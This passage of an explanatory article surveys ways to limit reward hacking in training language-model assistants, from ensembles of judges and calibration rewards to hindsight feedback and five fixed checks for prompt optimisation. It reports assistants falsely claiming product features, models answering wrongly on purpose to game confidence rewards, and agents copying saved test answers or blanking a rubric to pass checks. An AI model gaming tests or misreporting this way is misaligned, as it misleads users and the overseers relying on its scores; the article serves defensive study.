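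*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* says harm is inevitable when developers optimise aggressively against an imperfect proxy and allow a large KL divergence, though this depends on which outputs the proxy scores wrongly.

Early stopping had the same effect as a KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and it also requires deciding where to stop. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes one procedure for deciding this, adapted from a 2023 method called constrained PPO. The researchers trained policies to maximise a reward model without a KL penalty and compared the scores with those of a gold model. They repeated this several times and used the most cautious stopping score as the limit for training later policies.

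This procedure needs a gold model, which a company with live users doesn't have. The company would have to pay people to judge samples from each stage of training instead.

Developers can also give user signals less weight. In Han and colleagues' test at Meta, cutting the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 eliminated about 65 percent of the gain in hearts and about three quarters of the loss in helpfulness. It removed only 38 percent of the extra farewells and none of the rise in safety violations. Both versions also had a KL penalty.

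### Combining scorers

An *ensemble* scores each output with several reward models or judges and combines the results, usually by averaging. If only one scorer overrates an output, averaging reduces the error, but it doesn't remove errors that all the scorers share.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show how much this matters. If J judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as this number of independent judges would:

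Effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.56, and a panel with that correlation would be worth less than 1.8 independent judges however large it was. The four judges may have been worth somewhat more than 1.5, because the researchers measured errors against another model's scores, and that model's own mistakes look like errors that the whole panel shares.

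They also derive an upper limit on how far the winning reply's score can exceed its quality when a system selects among K candidates. If the errors have no extreme outliers and there is no constant offset, the average excess is at most:

σ · √(2 log K / effective number of judges)

where σ is the standard deviation of a single judge's error. With 32 candidates, this gives 2.6σ for one judge, 2.1σ for the four correlated judges and 1.3σ for four independent ones.

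Disagreement between judges is a poor warning sign that their average score is wrong. Suppose a reply deserves 0.5. Three judges who give it 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 disagree widely but have the right average, while three who all give it 0.9 agree and are wrong. The second set of scores would be the same if the reply deserved 0.9, so no analysis of the scores alone can detect the error.

Afrin and Shihab tested panels of judges on school maths problems, where they could check the answers. A very small model wrote 32 answers to each problem, only about 3 percent of them correct, and the judges selected one. A panel that averaged five judges selected a correct answer for 10 percent of the 120 test problems. About 37 percent of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so the panel missed most of those it could have got right.

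Five judges still did better than one, by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. They also overestimated the selected answer by less, and this effect was clearer. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores selected significantly better answers than the plain average. The test covers only one task and one weak model, so it gives little idea of how large the benefit would be for a current assistant.

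*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models did better than a single reward model, and that they generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. Some reward hacking survived even in the more varied ensembles because all the members made similar errors.

More optimisation can also undo the early benefit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on the combined judgments of several evaluators. Accuracy on school maths improved at first, then fell while the combined reward kept rising. The same thing had happened with a single evaluator, although the combined reward's curve was smoother. Similarly, in Zhou's experiments, training against three judges raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted.

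Ensembles may help even less when the labels come from users. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested them in Gao and colleagues' setting, which uses a gold model in place of people, so the results don't cover labels that differ from what people want. If users reward flattery, ten reward models trained on their ratings will all learn to reward it, and their scores will agree.

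### A minimum score for helpfulness

When a reward adds several scores together, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. A constraint prevents this by ruling out any output that falls below a minimum on one score before the rest are compared on the other.

Suppose the support assistant has two possible replies:

| Reply | Helpfulness | User signal | Average | Passes a helpfulness floor of 0.8? |
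|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | No |

With equal weights, the assistant sends B. With the floor, it sends A, however much users like B.

The floor doesn't protect helpfulness above 0.8. A third reply with a helpfulness of 0.81 and a user signal of 1.0 would beat A, so optimisation will tend to push helpfulness down towards 0.8. The floor also depends on the helpfulness scorer, which may rate a convincing error well above the floor. If that scorer is a Bradley–Terry model, its scores have no fixed meaning, so the provider would have to set the floor relative to a reference reply to the same prompt.

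Han and colleagues proposed such a constraint for the heart reward but left it to future work. Their live test used only weighted rewards, so it provides no evidence about how well a floor would work on user signals. A floor would also require a change in their training, because it needs both the heart and helpfulness scores for the same reply, and they applied the two rewards to separate sets of prompts.

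The constrained PPO work described above already set limits on rule-based rewards and reward-model scores, but neither is a user signal. Users may respond to replies just above the minimum in ways that no reward model predicts.

### Asking after the consequences

A rating at the end of a chat depends on what the user expects to happen next, and the assistant can influence that expectation. *Hindsight feedback* comes after the user has learned the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on a simulated version of it:

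1. A simulated user with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks the assistant about three products.
2. The user buys one of them or nothing.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. The user compares the service from two assistants in the light of the outcomes, and the preferred one becomes the better example for training.

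Llama 3.1 70B played the users and simulated the outcomes, which don't depend on what the assistant told the user. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the assistant can't get a better rating by distorting it. For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained other assistants on ratings given before the outcome was known.

A utility score measured the benefit to users. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product costs $400 scores 0.8.

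In the simulations, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while utility fell below zero. The assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight feedback raised both satisfaction and utility.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people, who shopped in ten scenarios and rated the assistant both before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

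| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome are practically equal, so a company comparing these two assistants in an A/B test with end-of-chat ratings would have seen no difference, although one did its users much more harm. This is some of the most direct evidence that the timing of feedback matters, because real people gave the final ratings.

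However, the training ratings came from a language model, and the people in the study made imaginary purchases, chose their questions from a short menu and read prepared replies. The study didn't include the original Llama model, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from hindsight making the assistant better and how much from immediate feedback making it worse.

Training on hindsight feedback reduced sycophancy only slightly on a separate benchmark. The original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training on hindsight feedback (lower is better).

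The benefit may also be smaller outside shopping. A buyer soon discovers that a television lacks a feature, but someone the assistant convinced they were right in a quarrel may still be grateful a month later. For the support assistant, a simulated outcome would be of little use if the simulation left out the damaged cable in the street.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Another approach rewards the assistant for stating accurately how likely it is to be right, so that users know when to rely on it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, with this reward:

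R = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

The term 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so the model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70 percent, it earns an average of 0.49 by stating 0.7, compared with 0.40 by claiming certainty and 0.45 by stating 0.5. The highest possible average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

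Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model couldn't always know the answer. They measured *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
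|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration term almost eliminated the error in confidence on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets it halved the error, but confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, which is a large gap for an assistant that has to answer whatever people ask.

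The weight of the Brier term also matters. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared several such rewards and asked when a model could gain by answering wrongly on purpose. If the Brier term has weight k, an honest answer with accurate confidence earns on average:

p − k·p(1 − p)

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero gets a reward of 0, because the model has predicted its failure perfectly. When the weight k is 3, an honest answer gets less than 0 on average if its probability p of being correct is below two thirds. The model would then do best to give up on many questions it might have answered correctly. When k is 1 or less, giving up never gets a higher average reward than answering honestly.

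Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking* and showed in experiments that it can occur on practical datasets. Rewards that met their conditions resisted it. One reward that did not meet the conditions combined correctness with a logarithmic penalty, another common way to score forecasts.

Even rewards that are safe from this kind of hacking can favour overconfidence or underconfidence. The standard Brier reward penalises both equally, since the loss is (q − p)². Tan and colleagues designed rewards that penalise one more than the other, and models trained on them tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. A developer might accept some underconfidence in medical advice.

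All these rewards need answers that someone can check. If the provider replaced "correct" with "accepted by the user", the assistant would learn to predict acceptance. In the earlier comparison of two support assistants, customers accepted 97 percent of B's answers, although only 80 percent were right. B would get its highest average reward, 0.97² or 0.94, by stating a confidence of 0.97. Customers accepted 82 percent of the answers from A, the more cautious assistant, so its average reward would be at most 0.67. The reward would therefore favour the assistant that misled more customers and train it to overstate its confidence.

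### Keeping a measure outside the loop

All the safeguards so far depend on a measure of quality that the optimiser hasn't already exploited. OpenAI made a similar point after the April 2025 update, saying that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even if A/B tests looked good. Wahi's account of automatic prompt optimisation in contract review and code assessment shows how hard it is to keep the optimiser from exploiting such a measure.

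Some of Wahi's agents could browse their workspace files, which included saved results from earlier tests, and they copied the expected answers from those results. On a suite of 47 contract cases, they scored 100 percent. The same system scored 68.1 percent in a clean environment with no tools or saved results. Across six suites, runs with access to the answers always scored 100 percent, while clean runs scored between 35.3 and 88.9 percent.

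The clean environment also took away the agents' tools, and some agents got stuck trying to use them. Wahi had to change their instructions to stop this. Some of the drop may therefore have causes other than the missing answers.

A mistake in one test case exposed the cheating. The case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. The cheating agents passed it, even though no honest reading of the contract would produce that answer.

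In another case, an optimiser was supposed to improve a judge's instructions for rating code. It replaced the rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning usable scores. The testing software then gave every item a default score of 3 out of 5. These default scores were closer on average to the reference scores than the judge's original ratings were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the placeholder as the best version.

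Wahi also tuned a judge on 15 code directories until its scores exactly matched those of senior engineers in 80 percent of cases. On the full set of 54 directories, agreement fell to 51.9 percent. If the judge still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent. Engineers had scored only the original 15, and a model tuned to their scores had labelled the rest, so the drop reflects errors in those labels as well as overfitting.

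Rewriting the rubric didn't improve agreement on the full set. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6 to 51.9 percent, or five more directories. Zhou's more demanding version, in which the judge commits to its own answer first, had a much larger effect on maths problems.

### Wahi's five fixed checks

Wahi concludes that a language-model judge should advise, while fixed rules decide which changes to accept. He proposes five checks:

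| Check | How it works | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean sandbox | The agent runs without tools or access to earlier results | Copying the expected answers |
| Separate roles | Different models diagnose failures, draft changes and review them, and only a coordinator can run tests or apply changes | A model approving and applying its own change |
| Mechanical limits | Code rejects changes that contain too many edits or examples, tell the agent to use files or commands, or break the output format | Harmful changes that persuade the reviewer |
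| Frozen holdout | The models that draft and review changes never see some of the test cases | Memorising the tests |
| Canary cases | The suite includes cases that no honest agent can pass, and a pass triggers an investigation | Undetected access to the answers |

A change that fails a mechanical check is rejected even if the reviewing model approved it. After applying a change, the coordinator reruns the training cases and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

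Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds across ten suites. Six were for changes that lowered the pass rate after the reviewing model had approved them, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. Three were for changes that told the agent to read files or run commands, two were for changes with too many examples, one was for the empty rubric, and one was for a canary alarm.

This total probably overstates what the automated checks achieved. Elsewhere in the paper, Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the empty rubric, after the automatic selection had promoted it. The two changes with too many examples had followed the optimiser's instructions, which allowed more examples than the mechanical limit did. The six reversals are the best evidence, because a reviewing model had approved those changes before they failed in testing.

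The evidence for the holdout is weak. In the largest suite, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi thinks the similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence, but 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change a result by one case. Most of his other holdouts had four to eight cases, and he used no holdout for suites with fewer than 20 cases.

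No experiment compared the system with and without the five checks. All the models came from one company's family, most results are single runs, and Wahi couldn't release the system for others to test. He also lists problems that the checks don't solve, such as a judge that rates a typo as more serious than an illegal contract term.

The mechanical rules can catch only what their author anticipated. The conversation filters in Williams and colleagues' experiments had a similar weakness. They stopped false claims of success but missed subtler ways of hiding a failed booking. The optimiser can also game the reviewing model. It gets up to three attempts at each change and retains the reviewer's objections, so it may learn to satisfy the reviewer without improving the change.

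Wahi points out in a theoretical paper that a holdout and a second judge catch different failures. A holdout, which is a set of new cases scored by the same judge, can reveal memorised answers but not a trick that works on that judge in every case. A second judge can reveal the trick if it doesn't share the first judge's weakness. If developers keep choosing versions by their holdout score, that score gradually becomes part of the optimisation, and they need another set that nobody has used.

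Wahi designed these checks for prompts optimised against a language-model judge. He didn't test them on rewards from users, but some would carry over easily. The internet provider could run simulated chats in which the line test always crashes, so that any report of a completed test is false. It could also check a random sample of customers' connections the evening after a chat and never use those results in training. Customers' ratings wouldn't affect either measure, though the provider would have to avoid using the measures to choose each new version.
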